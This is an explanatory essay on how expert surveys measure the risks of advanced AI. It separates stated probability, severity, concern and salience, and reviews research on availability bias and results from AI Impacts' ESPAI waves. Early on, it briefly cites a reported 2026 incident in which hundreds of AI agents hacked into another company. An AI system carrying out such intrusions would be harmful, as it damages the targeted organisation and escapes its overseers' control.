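# Measuring what experts think about the risks of advanced AI, and separating likelihood from salience

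## Probability, severity, concern and salience

Expert surveys on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) collect judgements from people who study or build AI systems about the harm those systems might do. Most of that harm has not happened, so researchers cannot calculate its frequency from past cases and ask experts instead. The best-known effort is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research project AI Impacts has run since 2016 among researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the results of the 2024 wave. Other groups run standing panels and forecasting tournaments, or have experts rate long lists of risks. Depending on the survey, respondents may give a percentage, rate how bad an outcome would be, or name what worries them most. People who quote the results often treat these answers as interchangeable.

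To see the problem with that, suppose a researcher receives a survey that asks only what the greatest risk from AI is. It arrives in a week when every newspaper is covering an attack by AI systems, similar to the summer 2026 incident that the Los Angeles Times described as 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacking into another company (*Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). She answers "cyberattacks".

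### Four readings of one answer

She may think that a serious cyberattack is more likely than the other harms AI could do. The exact form of such a judgement is a **stated probability**, the chance a respondent gives that a defined event will happen by a defined date. Her one word has no number, defined event or date, so it is at best a hint of a stated probability.

Or she may think cyberattacks would do the most damage if they happened. **Severity**, also called impact, is how much harm an event would do if it happened, measured on a defined scale such as deaths or dollars. It doesn't depend on how likely the event is, so someone can consider the collapse of every power grid on a continent both extremely severe and nearly impossible.

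**Concern** is how much a respondent says a risk worries them, or whether they name it among their top worries. It usually depends on probability and severity, but it can also depend on how soon the harm might come, whether anybody is working on it, and whether it falls in the respondent's own field. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), respondents gave probabilities of extinction and separately judged how much concern various scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. For each of eleven scenarios, at least a third of respondents chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern. A respondent can be extremely concerned about all eleven, but their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes cannot add up to more than 100%.

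The expert may have thought of cyberattacks first because she had read about one at breakfast. **Salience** is how readily a risk comes to mind, whatever its probability or severity. She does not report salience, and probably could not say how large it is, but it affects the answers she does report. It affects open questions like hers the most, because she cannot name a risk she fails to recall. Salience can also raise the probability she states, through the availability heuristic, which is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind.

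She may also have learned from the attack that AI systems can do things she had thought they couldn't, in which case it was sensible to raise her probability. Her answer would be the same either way, so someone who sees only the word "cyberattacks" can't tell whether she learned anything from the attack.

### Expected harm

Probability and severity combine in **expected harm**: the probability of each possible outcome multiplied by its severity, summed over all the outcomes. In symbols,

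Expected harm = p₁ × s₁ + p₂ × s₂ + … + pₙ × sₙ

where p₁ is the chance of the first outcome and s₁ the harm it would do, and so on down the list. The outcomes must not overlap, or the sum counts the same deaths twice.

In this example with invented numbers, two risks cover the same ten-year period. Risk A has a 2% chance of killing a million people, and Risk B has a 20% chance of killing ten thousand. Each otherwise kills nobody.

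- Risk A: 0.02 × 1,000,000 = 20,000 expected deaths
- Risk B: 0.20 × 10,000 = 2,000 expected deaths

If risk B is ten times as likely as risk A, but A would be a hundred times as severe, then A's expected harm is ten times B's.

Suppose that on Monday a researcher estimates the probability and death toll of each risk, then ranks her worries, with A first and B second. On Tuesday a story about a near miss with B fills the front pages. She reads it closely and decides it contains nothing she did not already know. On Wednesday she answers the same questions again.

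| | Monday | Wednesday |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of A | 2% | 2% |
| Chance of B | 20% | 20% |
| Deaths if A happens | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Deaths if B happens | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected deaths, A | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Expected deaths, B | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| First in her list of worries | A | B |

Her colleagues have talked about B for two days, and she thinks of B when she picks up the form. A journalist who saw only the two lists would report that experts now regard B as the greater danger, although neither of her estimates has changed.

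A higher probability for B could not by itself have justified the new order on grounds of expected harm. If the story had convinced her that B was certain, B's expected toll would have risen to 10,000, which is still half of A's. She would also have had to raise her estimate of B's death toll, to more than 100,000 if the chance stayed at 20%. She has not made a mistake, since nobody told her to rank her worries by expected harm. A colleague who ranks by likelihood would already have put B first on Monday.

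Each risk in this example had a single death toll. Real risks have a range of possible tolls, which one number for severity can't show. Suppose that Risk C kills about a thousand people whenever it happens. When Risk D happens, it kills nobody in 999 cases out of 1,000 and a million people in the remaining case. Both kill about a thousand people on average. An expert asked how severe D is could honestly answer "zero" (the typical case), "a thousand" (the average) or "a million" (the worst case). Statisticians call the rare, extreme end of such a range the tail, and all of D's harm is in the tail.

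Rating scales have the same weakness. A rating of 3 out of 5 may come from an expert who is sure of moderate harm, or from one who cannot choose between 1 and 5. Collecting a probability for each level of severity avoids this problem. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did this with 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

### What counts as a catastrophe

A probability for the worst level of severity means little without a definition of where that level begins and a date by which the event must happen. In *The problem with P(doom)*, the columnist Tim Harford (2026) says that any forecast needs an objective measure and a deadline. Without them, two experts can both say "10%" but mean different events, and no later observation could show either of them wrong.

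People who discuss AI risk use the word "catastrophe" for at least three different outcomes.

*Extinction* is the death of everyone, or of so many people that the species does not recover. The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which gathered forecasts in 2022 from experts and people with strong forecasting records, counted a world population below 5,000 as extinction.

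*Permanent disempowerment* leaves people alive, but they lose control over their own future and never regain it. It can happen without a war or any single disaster. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a paper by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues that attributes the danger to interactions among many social systems, "each individually moving away from human influence and control".

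A *mass-casualty catastrophe* kills some stated number of people and leaves survivors who may rebuild, but that number varies widely between studies. Ezra Karger, who led the XPT, explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that his team asked separately about extinction and about the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* uses nearly the same threshold for the institute's standing panel of AI experts, more than 10% of the population, which is over 800 million people. Saeri and colleagues' top level of harm starts at a million deaths, roughly eight hundred times fewer, and also includes financial losses above $100 billion even if nobody dies. An expert could consistently give harm at that level a far higher probability than the death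 of 10% of the population.

The three outcomes can't be measured on one scale either. A sudden extinction would pass any threshold set in deaths, but disempowerment might not kill anybody. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces the ESPAI question that journalists quote most, in which AI Impacts asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". If AI killed a billion people and the rest recovered, the outcome would meet the institute's 10% threshold but wouldn't count under the ESPAI question. If everyone lived on without any say in the world's affairs, the outcome would count under the ESPAI question but wouldn't meet the threshold. The two surveys' figures can therefore differ without their respondents disagreeing.

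Public debate groups these outcomes under the label p(doom), short for "probability of doom". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates from below 0.01% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy) and warns that "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment. Different definitions could hardly explain a gap that wide, but they can easily make smaller gaps hard to interpret. For example, Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) credits Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, with a 25% estimate of human extinction within the next few decades. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) instead quotes him as giving 10–25% to something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale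 of human civilization", which could include catastrophes that most people survive.

An estimate's deadline matters as much as its threshold. The experts on the institute's panel put an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050, a nearly sevenfold difference due only to the deadline. The ESPAI wording above has no deadline, so one respondent may be thinking of this century and another of the next thousand years. Deadlines also change when reporters repeat an estimate. The Los Angeles Times reported in the body of its article that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, saw a greater than 10% chance of extinction from AI "within the next decade", but the summary at the top used "this decade", which in September 2026 had a little over three years left. If the yearly risk were constant, a 10% chance over ten years would be only about 3% over the remaining time.

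### Mean and median

Survey organisers usually summarise hundreds of answers with a mean (the sum of the answers divided by their number) or a median (the middle answer when they are sorted by size). For estimates of catastrophe, the two can differ greatly.

If five people put the probability of a disaster at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 82%, the median is 5% and the mean is 20%, which is higher than four of the five answers. If the last answer were 32% instead, the mean would fall to 10% and the median would still be 5%. Answers like these are skewed, with most near zero, the lowest possible value, and a few much higher.

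Answers to the ESPAI extinction question are skewed in this way, with a mean well above the median. In 2023 the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. For the 2024 wave, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in a Hungarian business outlet, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. A newspaper could truthfully report that researchers' estimates had doubled in a year, using the median, or that they had risen by about two percentage points, using the mean. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median may jump from 5% to 10% when only a modest share of respondents change their minds.

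Forecasts of dates skew in the same way. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey from the early 2010s that asked experts by what year they saw a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence. The available answers ranged from 2012 to 5000. The median answer was 2040, but the mean was 2081 because some experts chose much later years and none could choose a year much earlier than the survey date.

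Whether to use the median or the mean depends on the purpose. The median describes the respondent in the middle, and a few careless or extreme answers barely move it. A decision-maker who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right, and who wants a probability for the expected-harm formula, needs the mean. In the five-person example the mean is 20%, but it falls to 4.5% without one person's answer. Neither figure shows how far people disagree, so it helps to also have the share of respondents who gave at least a certain probability. Portfolio reports that, across the three versions of the 2024 extinction question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

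### Where the numbers go

These distinctions matter more because the survey results have spread beyond journals into mainstream debate. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes extinction from AI as a question in mainstream scientific and policy debate. A Los Angeles Times article based its headline on the 10% figure and also discussed a bill in Congress that would ban the development of superintelligence until a regulator sets safety rules.

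*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* bases its draft treaty partly on a 2023 survey result: 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The paper states that the question was conditional on AI first outperforming humans at every task. This condition is easy to drop when repeating the result, but the probability is different without it. Someone who gives such AI a 50% chance of ever existing, and a 10% chance of disaster if it does, puts only a 5% chance on disaster by that route.

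News coverage also confuses concern with probability. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* used the phrase "what experts fear most" to introduce probabilities that experts had estimated, such as 21.5% for catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities. The distinction matters to risk managers because the international risk-management standard ISO 31000, as Saeri and colleagues summarise it, advises organisations to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood and to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. Organisations can't do this from a list of top worries, because they need a probability and a severity for each risk.

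Some critics doubt that the probabilities belong in the calculation either. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that estimates of extinction from AI are not based on any validated model or method, and that people trust a number more than they would trust the same hunch in words. Better definitions do not answer this objection, because a respondent can know exactly which event and date a question covers and still be guessing. They do make clear what the guess is about, which a list of worries does not.

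## How salience enters judgements of risk

If an expert judges how likely something is by what she remembers, news of a cyberattack can change the probability she states as well as her list of worries. Psychologists have studied this kind of judgement since the early 1970s, mostly with students and with questions that have a known answer, such as how many Americans die of asthma each year. They can therefore measure the error in people's estimates, which nobody can yet do for estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe.

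### What comes to mind easily

Tversky and Kahneman (1973) introduced the availability heuristic in *Availability* and tested it in ten studies. In the best known, people judged whether a word picked at random from an English text is more likely to start with a given letter, such as K, or to have it as the third letter. Words that start with K are much easier to think of, but a typical text has about twice as many with K in third place. Of 152 people asked about five consonants that all appear more often in third place, 105 judged most of the five to be more common in first place. In other versions of the study, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

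This well-known result has another possible explanation. Only eight consonants are more common as the third letter of a word than as the first, and the experimenters chose their five from those eight. Someone who relied on the rule that most consonants appear more often at the start of a word would have been wrong about all five, without comparing how easily any words came to mind.

Their experiment with names is harder to explain away. Participants heard a recorded list of 39 names, 19 of very famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Some then wrote down the names they remembered, on average 12.3 of the famous ones and 8.4 of the less famous ones. Another 99 judged whether the list contained more men or more women, and 80 chose the sex with the famous names, which was the smaller group.

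People recalled more of the famous names and presumably recalled them more easily, so the experiment can't show whether they relied on the number of names or the ease of recall. Norbert Schwarz and colleagues (1991) separated the two by asking people to recall either six or twelve occasions when they had behaved assertively, and then to rate their own assertiveness. Twelve examples are better evidence than six, but most people struggle to find the last few. Those who recalled twelve rated themselves as less assertive than those who recalled six. The pattern reversed when the examples were of unassertive behaviour. People apparently concluded from the difficulty of recall that such occasions must be rare.

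The eleventh and twelfth examples may also have been weak, which would itself lower the ratings. To test this, Schwarz and colleagues played music that they said would affect memory. Participants who could blame the music for their difficulty stopped treating it as a sign of rarity, as expected if the feeling of difficulty had lowered the ratings. An expert who has to list ten routes to an AI disaster before estimating its probability might therefore give a lower figure than one who has to list two.

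People don't always rely on how easily examples come to mind. Vaughn (1999) had students list either three or eight study methods that could earn them a top grade, then predict their results. The length of the list affected their predictions only early in the term, and only for their hardest exam. When they had a good idea of how they would do, they ignored how hard the listing had been.

### Causes of death and the news

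Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) then studied judgements of real dangers in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*. They compiled official US death rates for 41 causes of death and made 106 pairs of causes. They asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, which cause in each pair killed more people and by what ratio.

Strokes killed 85% more people than all accidents combined, but only 20% of the students and 23% of the League members said that strokes killed more. Most students thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, but asthma killed about twenty times as many. About 70% of each group thought homicide was more common than suicide, although suicide was more common.

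In a further experiment, students estimated the yearly number of deaths directly and made two separate errors. One was to overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones, which had little to do with how dramatic the causes were. The students were told as a guide that road accidents caused 50,000 deaths a year. On average, they estimated that botulism caused 379 deaths a year, when the true figure was 2, and that heart disease caused 25,900, when the true figure was 738,000. If the same happens with AI, people may overstate a very small probability of catastrophe even when AI is not in the news.

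The other error varied by cause of death. Compared with their estimates for other causes of similar frequency, the students' figures were too high for floods, tornadoes and cancer, and too low for diabetes, asthma and tuberculosis. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that news coverage was responsible, so they counted the deaths reported in six months' worth of issues of the local paper in Eugene, Oregon, and found 278 from homicide and 29 from suicide. The number of reported deaths correlated with this second error at between 0.56 and 0.59 (where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation), a stronger correlation than they found for any of the other seven characteristics they measured.

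Barbara Combs and Paul Slovic (1979) extended the count to a second newspaper, on the other side of the country. In the passage that *Charting Death* quotes, they report finding about three times as many articles about homicides as about all diseases. By the official rates that Lichtenstein and colleagues used, diseases killed about 90 times as many people as homicides. More recently, Our World in Data compared American deaths in 2023 with coverage by the New York Times, the Washington Post and Fox News. Homicides and drug overdoses still received more coverage than their share of deaths, while heart disease and cancer received less, according to FlowingData's *mortality in the news vs what we usually die from* (2025).

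Lichtenstein and colleagues told 30 students that people tend to overestimate memorable and heavily publicised causes of death, and asked them not to let this affect their answers. The students did no better than people who had received no warning.

For decades, textbooks presented these studies as evidence that distorted news produces distorted estimates. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, pointed out that the 1978 paper never tested this statistically. He found two replications, one German and one Swiss, that had measured both news coverage and people's estimates. In all three datasets, the media overreported dramatic causes, but only the 1978 participants overestimated them relative to undramatic ones. Across the three datasets, the results were about seven times more probable if drama made no difference to people's errors than if it did.

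The number of cases people could recall among their own relatives, friends and acquaintances did predict the estimates. This is still an effect of availability. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) give the example of someone who judges the risk of a heart attack by thinking of acquaintances who have had one. But people seem to give more weight to cases they know personally than to ones they have read about.

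Pachur compared only the order in which people ranked the causes, so he could have missed errors in the size of their estimates. He also says the news may affect how much people worry about a risk. His result therefore gives reason to expect news coverage to affect a list of worries more reliably than it affects an estimate of frequency.

### Imagined outcomes and detailed descriptions

There are no cases to recall for an event that has never happened. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people instead try to construct a story that leads from the present to the event. The event seems likely if a convincing story comes easily, and impossible if none comes. They expected, for example, that people who watched a film in which an accident starts a nuclear war would then think such a war more probable.

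John Carroll (1978) tested whether imagining an outcome, without learning anything new about it, makes people think it more likely. During the 1976 US presidential campaign, he asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who had imagined a Carter victory were more likely to predict one. In a second experiment, people who imagined a good season for a university football team were more likely to predict that it would play in a major end-of-season game. Asking people to explain the imagined outcome as well did not strengthen the effect.

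People made these predictions soon after the imagining, so the experiments don't show how long the effect lasts. Sjöberg and Engelberg (2010) tested something close to the cinema example by showing people films about dramatic risks. Afterwards, some viewers thought the risk was higher and others thought it was lower, but these changes had faded ten days later. A survey sent out in the week of a major AI incident could pick up a similar change that would be gone by the following month.

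The wording of a question can also supply the details that a respondent would otherwise have to imagine. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) built support theory around this. They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of *support*, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems to the person judging. The judged probability of A rather than its alternative B is A's share of the total:

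P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s(A) is the support for A and s(B) the support for B. Breaking A into parts ("unpacking" it) tends to increase its support, because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes each one more salient.

Suppose a respondent's support for "AI causes a catastrophe by 2050" is 5 and her support for "it does not" is 95, so she gives a probability of 5%. Another version of the questionnaire asks about a catastrophe "through an engineered pandemic, an accidental war, the collapse of power grids, or in any other way". Her support for these four parts is 4, 3, 2 and 1, for a total of 10.

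- Short description: 5 / (5 + 95) = 5%
- Detailed description: 10 / (10 + 95) = 9.5%

Her answer has almost doubled, although both versions describe the same event. If the questionnaire also listed ways the world might avoid a catastrophe, and this doubled her support for that side to 190, her answer would return to 10 / 200, or 5%. Detail therefore raises an outcome's probability only when the questionnaire describes that outcome more fully than the alternative.

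Tversky and Koehler found this pattern when they asked Stanford students about causes of death. On average, the students gave a 58% probability that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause. Their average estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%. Steven Sloman and colleagues (2004) later found that listing untypical examples can instead lower the judged probability, apparently because people then concentrate on weak examples and neglect strong ones. Someone who reads about a catastrophe "through a stock-market crash or any other cause" might well give a lower figure than someone who reads only the word "catastrophe".

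### Feelings about a risk

A vivid example often produces fear or anger, which can also affect judgement. Melissa Finucane and colleagues (2000) studied the affect heuristic, in which people use a general good or bad feeling about something to answer specific questions about it. Among technologies in use, those with high risks tend to have high benefits, because few people would tolerate a danger that brought them nothing. The researchers wanted to explain why people who think a technology is risky nevertheless usually think it brings little benefit.

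The inverse link between perceived risk and perceived benefit was stronger when participants had to answer quickly. In a second experiment, participants read about nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives. Information that the benefits were large tended to lower their estimate of the risk, although it did not include anything about risk. Information that the risk was low also tended to raise their estimate of the benefits.

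The obvious explanation is that one feeling produced both answers. A participant might also have reasoned, sensibly, that a country wouldn't rely on a useful technology unless somebody had made it safe. The two explanations are even harder to tell apart in an AI survey, where a researcher who expects great benefits and little danger may be reporting one feeling twice or may have good reasons for both answers.

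Strong feelings can also make people less sensitive to probability. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) called this probability neglect, in which people concentrate on how bad an outcome would be and hardly consider how likely it is. He drew on an experiment in which Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee (2001) asked people how much they would pay to avoid two unpleasant outcomes.

| Outcome to avoid | Typical payment at a 1% chance | Typical payment at a 99% chance |
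|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| A painful electric shock | $7 | $10 |

To avoid the loss of money, people paid roughly what the probability justified. To avoid the shock, they paid less than 50% more when it was 99 times as likely. The payments were hypothetical, and a small chance of a shock may be unpleasant to live with even if the shock never comes, so the $7 may not be entirely a mistake. But anyone who tried to infer the probability from the shock payments would get it badly wrong. The same is true of ratings of concern, since two people may both be "extremely concerned" about extinction from AI although one gives it a 1% chance and the other 50%.

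### How a risk becomes salient to a whole group

People in the experiments so far judged alone, but outside the laboratory they learn about most dangers from one another. Roger Kasperson and colleagues (1988) proposed a framework for this called the social amplification of risk. Information about a hazard passes through "stations", such as scientists, journalists, campaign groups, government agencies and friends. At each station, people select some details, drop others, and may add drama or reassurance, so the message can become stronger or weaker. The public reaction then has further effects, including lost sales, lawsuits and new regulations. The usual example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which killed nobody at the time but was very costly for the nuclear industry.

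The framework has no founding experiment. Because it allows for both amplification and attenuation, it can describe almost any public reaction after the fact, which makes it hard to refute. It is most useful as a list of possible causes to check when a risk gets far more or far less attention than one would expect from its record.

Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein (1999) described a more specific process, the availability cascade. Some people hear others express alarm and, knowing little about the subject, take the alarm as evidence. Others have private doubts but go along to avoid looking callous or ignorant. Every new expression of alarm makes the danger easier to recall, which convinces more people, who express alarm in turn. Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for activists or companies that understand this process and set it off on purpose.

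Their evidence comes from case histories, including Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State next to a chemical waste dump, and the scare over Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. They argue that the alarm in these cases was far out of proportion to the danger, and they want expert bodies to rank risks by objective measures. Slovic has argued for giving the public's view more weight. If people think that one kind of death is worse than another, he sees no error in spending more to prevent it. The dispute is partly about whether salience has distorted people's estimates, and partly about whether anything besides estimated deaths should count.

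Cascades matter for surveys of AI researchers because the field is small and its members read each other's estimates. If fifty respondents took their 10% estimate from the same well-known essay, their answers provide little more evidence than the essay does. An anonymous questionnaire removes much of the pressure to give a respectable number, but it doesn't remove the influence of estimates respondents have already heard.

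### Whether experts are exempt

Most participants in these experiments were students or ordinary members of the public. *Rating the Risks* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1979) seemed to show that experts judge risk more accurately. Several groups rated the risk of thirty activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. The ratings of fifteen professional risk assessors correlated with annual deaths at 0.92, compared with 0.62 for League of Women Voters members and 0.50 for students. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the thirty, while the experts ranked it twentieth.

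The lay groups rated nuclear power the riskiest of all thirty items, even though they estimated that it caused the fewest deaths in an ordinary year. They were thinking about a possible disaster, while the experts took "risk" to mean something close to annual deaths. A good part of the gap between the groups came from a difference in how they understood the question.

Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, objected that the fifteen experts came from several professions and that none of them could have been a specialist in all thirty hazards. When he surveyed specialists in nuclear waste, they rated its risk lower than the public did, but much the same considerations influenced both groups' ratings. Gene Rowe and George Wright (2001) reviewed nine studies that compared experts with lay people and found little evidence that the experts had judged risks more accurately. In many of the studies,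 the groups also differed in age, sex or education, so any differences in their judgements might not have been due to expertise.

Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002) then ran a fairer test with insurance underwriters, who assess such risks for a living. The underwriters judged the frequency of lethal events more accurately than students did, but only slightly. Both groups put the events in roughly the right order, but overestimated the chances of dying from them and underestimated how much those chances differed.

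People can underestimate causes they aren't shown, which is a worry for anyone who surveys experts. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed participants a fault tree, a diagram that divides the possible causes of a failure into branches, and asked them to estimate each branch's share of failures. The tree covered reasons why a car might not start, such as a weak battery or a fault in the fuel system, and its last branch was "all other problems". Students who saw the full diagram gave that branch 7.8%. Another group saw the diagram with three branches removed. The missing causes now belonged under "all other problems", so its share should have risen to about 47%, but the students gave it only 14%.

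Professional mechanics made the same mistake. They increased the share they gave to the last branch, but by much less than the missing causes required. They must have repaired many ignition faults, yet when the diagram did not show a cause, they largely left it out of their estimates. Mechanics learn to find the fault in the car in front of them, and have no reason to keep a tally of all the cars that wouldn't start.

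Tversky and Kahneman reported a similar result from an earlier study of six editors of a student publication. The editors judged whether pairs of letters from their own writing more likely came from the beginnings or the ends of words, and all six favoured beginnings. Tversky and Kahneman added that they knew of no reason to think stockbrokers, political analysts or research psychologists less prone to such errors.

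Not every study of professionals has found an effect. Heath, Acklin and Wiley (1991) questioned 331 physicians about catching HIV at work and found no strong relation between how available information about AIDS was to them and how risky they thought their work was. Together, the studies suggest that experts do well when they know the relevant statistics, or at least the rough order of the risks. When they have to estimate a frequency from memory or rely on a list someone else drew up, they make the same kinds of error as everyone else, though sometimes smaller ones.

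### Judging an event that has no record

Experts have no statistics on AI catastrophes against which to check their estimates. A risk assessor who overestimates deaths from tornadoes can look up the true figure, and an underwriter who misjudges a disease eventually sees the claims. An AI researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance and a colleague who gives it 0.1% will get no such correction, and nobody else can measure their errors either. Researchers who study these estimates can only check whether they are consistent, for instance by testing whether they change when the same event is described differently. Later sections describe surveys and experiments that do this.

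Experts judging the risk of an AI takeover also lack the personal experience that guided people in Pachur's analysis, since nobody knows someone who died in one. That leaves news about smaller incidents, fiction, and arguments from colleagues. People who normally discount the news may rely on it more when they have nothing better, but none of the three datasets can show whether they do, because they include only causes with recorded deaths.

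Salience can lower estimates of risk as well as raise them. Tversky and Kahneman quote the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people living on flood plains treated the worst flood they remembered as the worst that could happen. He called them "prisoners of their experience". A researcher who has only seen AI systems fail in minor ways may underestimate the risk for the same reason, while a colleague who spends every day thinking about how AI could escape human control may overestimate it because such scenarios come to mind too easily. It would be wrong to discount every high estimate as a product of headlines, since low estimates may reflect a failure of imagination.

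The lack of a record also makes it reasonable to react more strongly to a single event. An insurer who has seen 1,000 fires in 100,000 house-years puts the yearly chance of a fire at 1%, and one more fire barely changes that. Someone who has watched for ten years without seeing a certain kind of accident has much less evidence. Under Laplace's rule of succession, the chance of an accident in the next year is the number of past events plus one, divided by the number of years plus two, which gives 1/12, or about 8%. If the accident then happens in year eleven, the estimate nearly doubles to 2/13, or about 15%.

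The rule assumes that the chance is the same every year, which is surely false for AI. It also counts only events of the kind being estimated, and a break-in by AI agents is a different kind of event from extinction. How much such an incident should change an expert's estimate depends on how likely she thinks the same weaknesses are to lead to something worse. Two experts can reasonably disagree about that, so the same incident may justifiably raise one expert's estimate much more than the other's.

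## Surveys that ask AI researchers for the probability of catastrophe

The results of a survey depend heavily on whom the organisers ask, since there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check answers against. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom faced this problem in their survey of 2012 and 2013, the forerunner of the later ones. They sent the same questionnaire to four groups and received 170 replies. One question told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist some day, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. People who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) gave an average of 24% to existential catastrophe, the worst outcome. The 29 people who replied from a list of the hundred most-cited authors in AI gave it an average of 8%. The average across all four groups was 18%, but it would have been different if more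 of the most-cited authors had replied.

### Who receives the survey

AI Impacts put a similar question to researchers in 2016, in the first wave of ESPAI, but chose its respondents by a fixed rule, inviting people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the Journal of Machine Learning Research. Katja Grace, who leads the project, says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods that her team writes to every author at these six venues whose contact details it can find. In 2023 that was about 20,000 people.

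The rule stops the organisers from favouring people who share their views. It also equates expertise with publishing in certain places, so it includes a doctoral student who co-wrote one paper on image recognition but may exclude someone who has studied accidents with automated systems for decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists a selection effect among the weaknesses of such surveys, since people who choose a career in AI may be more optimistic than others about what the technology can do. This optimism could also raise their estimates of danger, because only a very capable system could disempower humanity.

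The invitation to AI Impacts' 2023 survey described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The team also announces the survey in advance. It sends many reminders and pays participants ($50 each in 2023) to bring in researchers who have no strong feelings about the subject. Before using a question, the team tests it on people who explain aloud how they interpret it and how they arrive at an answer.

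### The extinction questions

AI Impacts wants to ask more questions than one person would be willing to answer, so it shows each respondent a random selection. Most questions go to between 5% and 50% of the sample. In 2023, 1,321 of the 2,778 respondents answered the general question on extinction, and nearly all the others answered a different version of it. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it.

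The extinction question has three versions. Each begins "What probability do you put on" and names the same outcome, human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Only the cause and the deadline differ:

| Version | Cause | Deadline | Share of respondents in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | "future AI advances" | none | about half |
| Loss of control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | none | about a quarter |
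| Hundred years | "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | about a quarter |

Respondents see one of these near the end. Earlier, they all answer a question much like Müller and Bostrom's, dividing their probability among five long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, which AI Impacts defines as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The worst of the five effects is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In the 2016 wave, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports, the median answer was 20% for "extremely good" and 5% for "extremely bad". The five medians added up to 80%, because medians need not total 100% even though each respondent's own answers should.

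In 2023, the median answer was 5% on three of the four questions and 10% on the other. AI Impacts argues from this that researchers as a whole put the risk at 5% or more. If a random quarter of them give a median of 5% for the next hundred years, the whole group should give at least 5% for all time, because the longer period includes the shorter one. The argument holds only if people answer consistently across wordings, which they often don't. Still, four questions with similar medians are better evidence than one.

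### The 2024 results

AI Impacts collected the latest wave in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of researchers who had published at the six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts calls the 2024 wave the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although its 2023 wave was much larger.

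The general question had a median answer of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. These figures did not depend much on the wording, since the mean across all three versions of the question was 18.2%. About half of the 1,489 people who answered any of the three versions gave at least 10%. A second press account, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (2026), gives the same median and a mean of 18%.

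AI Impacts says it doesn't know how respondents divide their probability between literal extinction and disempowerment. It suspects extinction is the smaller part, because some respondents wrote about other outcomes in their comments and AI researchers often seem more worried about things other than extinction. AI Impacts could find out by asking about the two separately.

Portfolio reports that 72% of the same researchers wanted more research on AI safety, but they disagreed about the pace of AI development. When AI Impacts asked which global pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace than the current one, 34% chose a slower pace and 29% chose no change. Respondents expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042.

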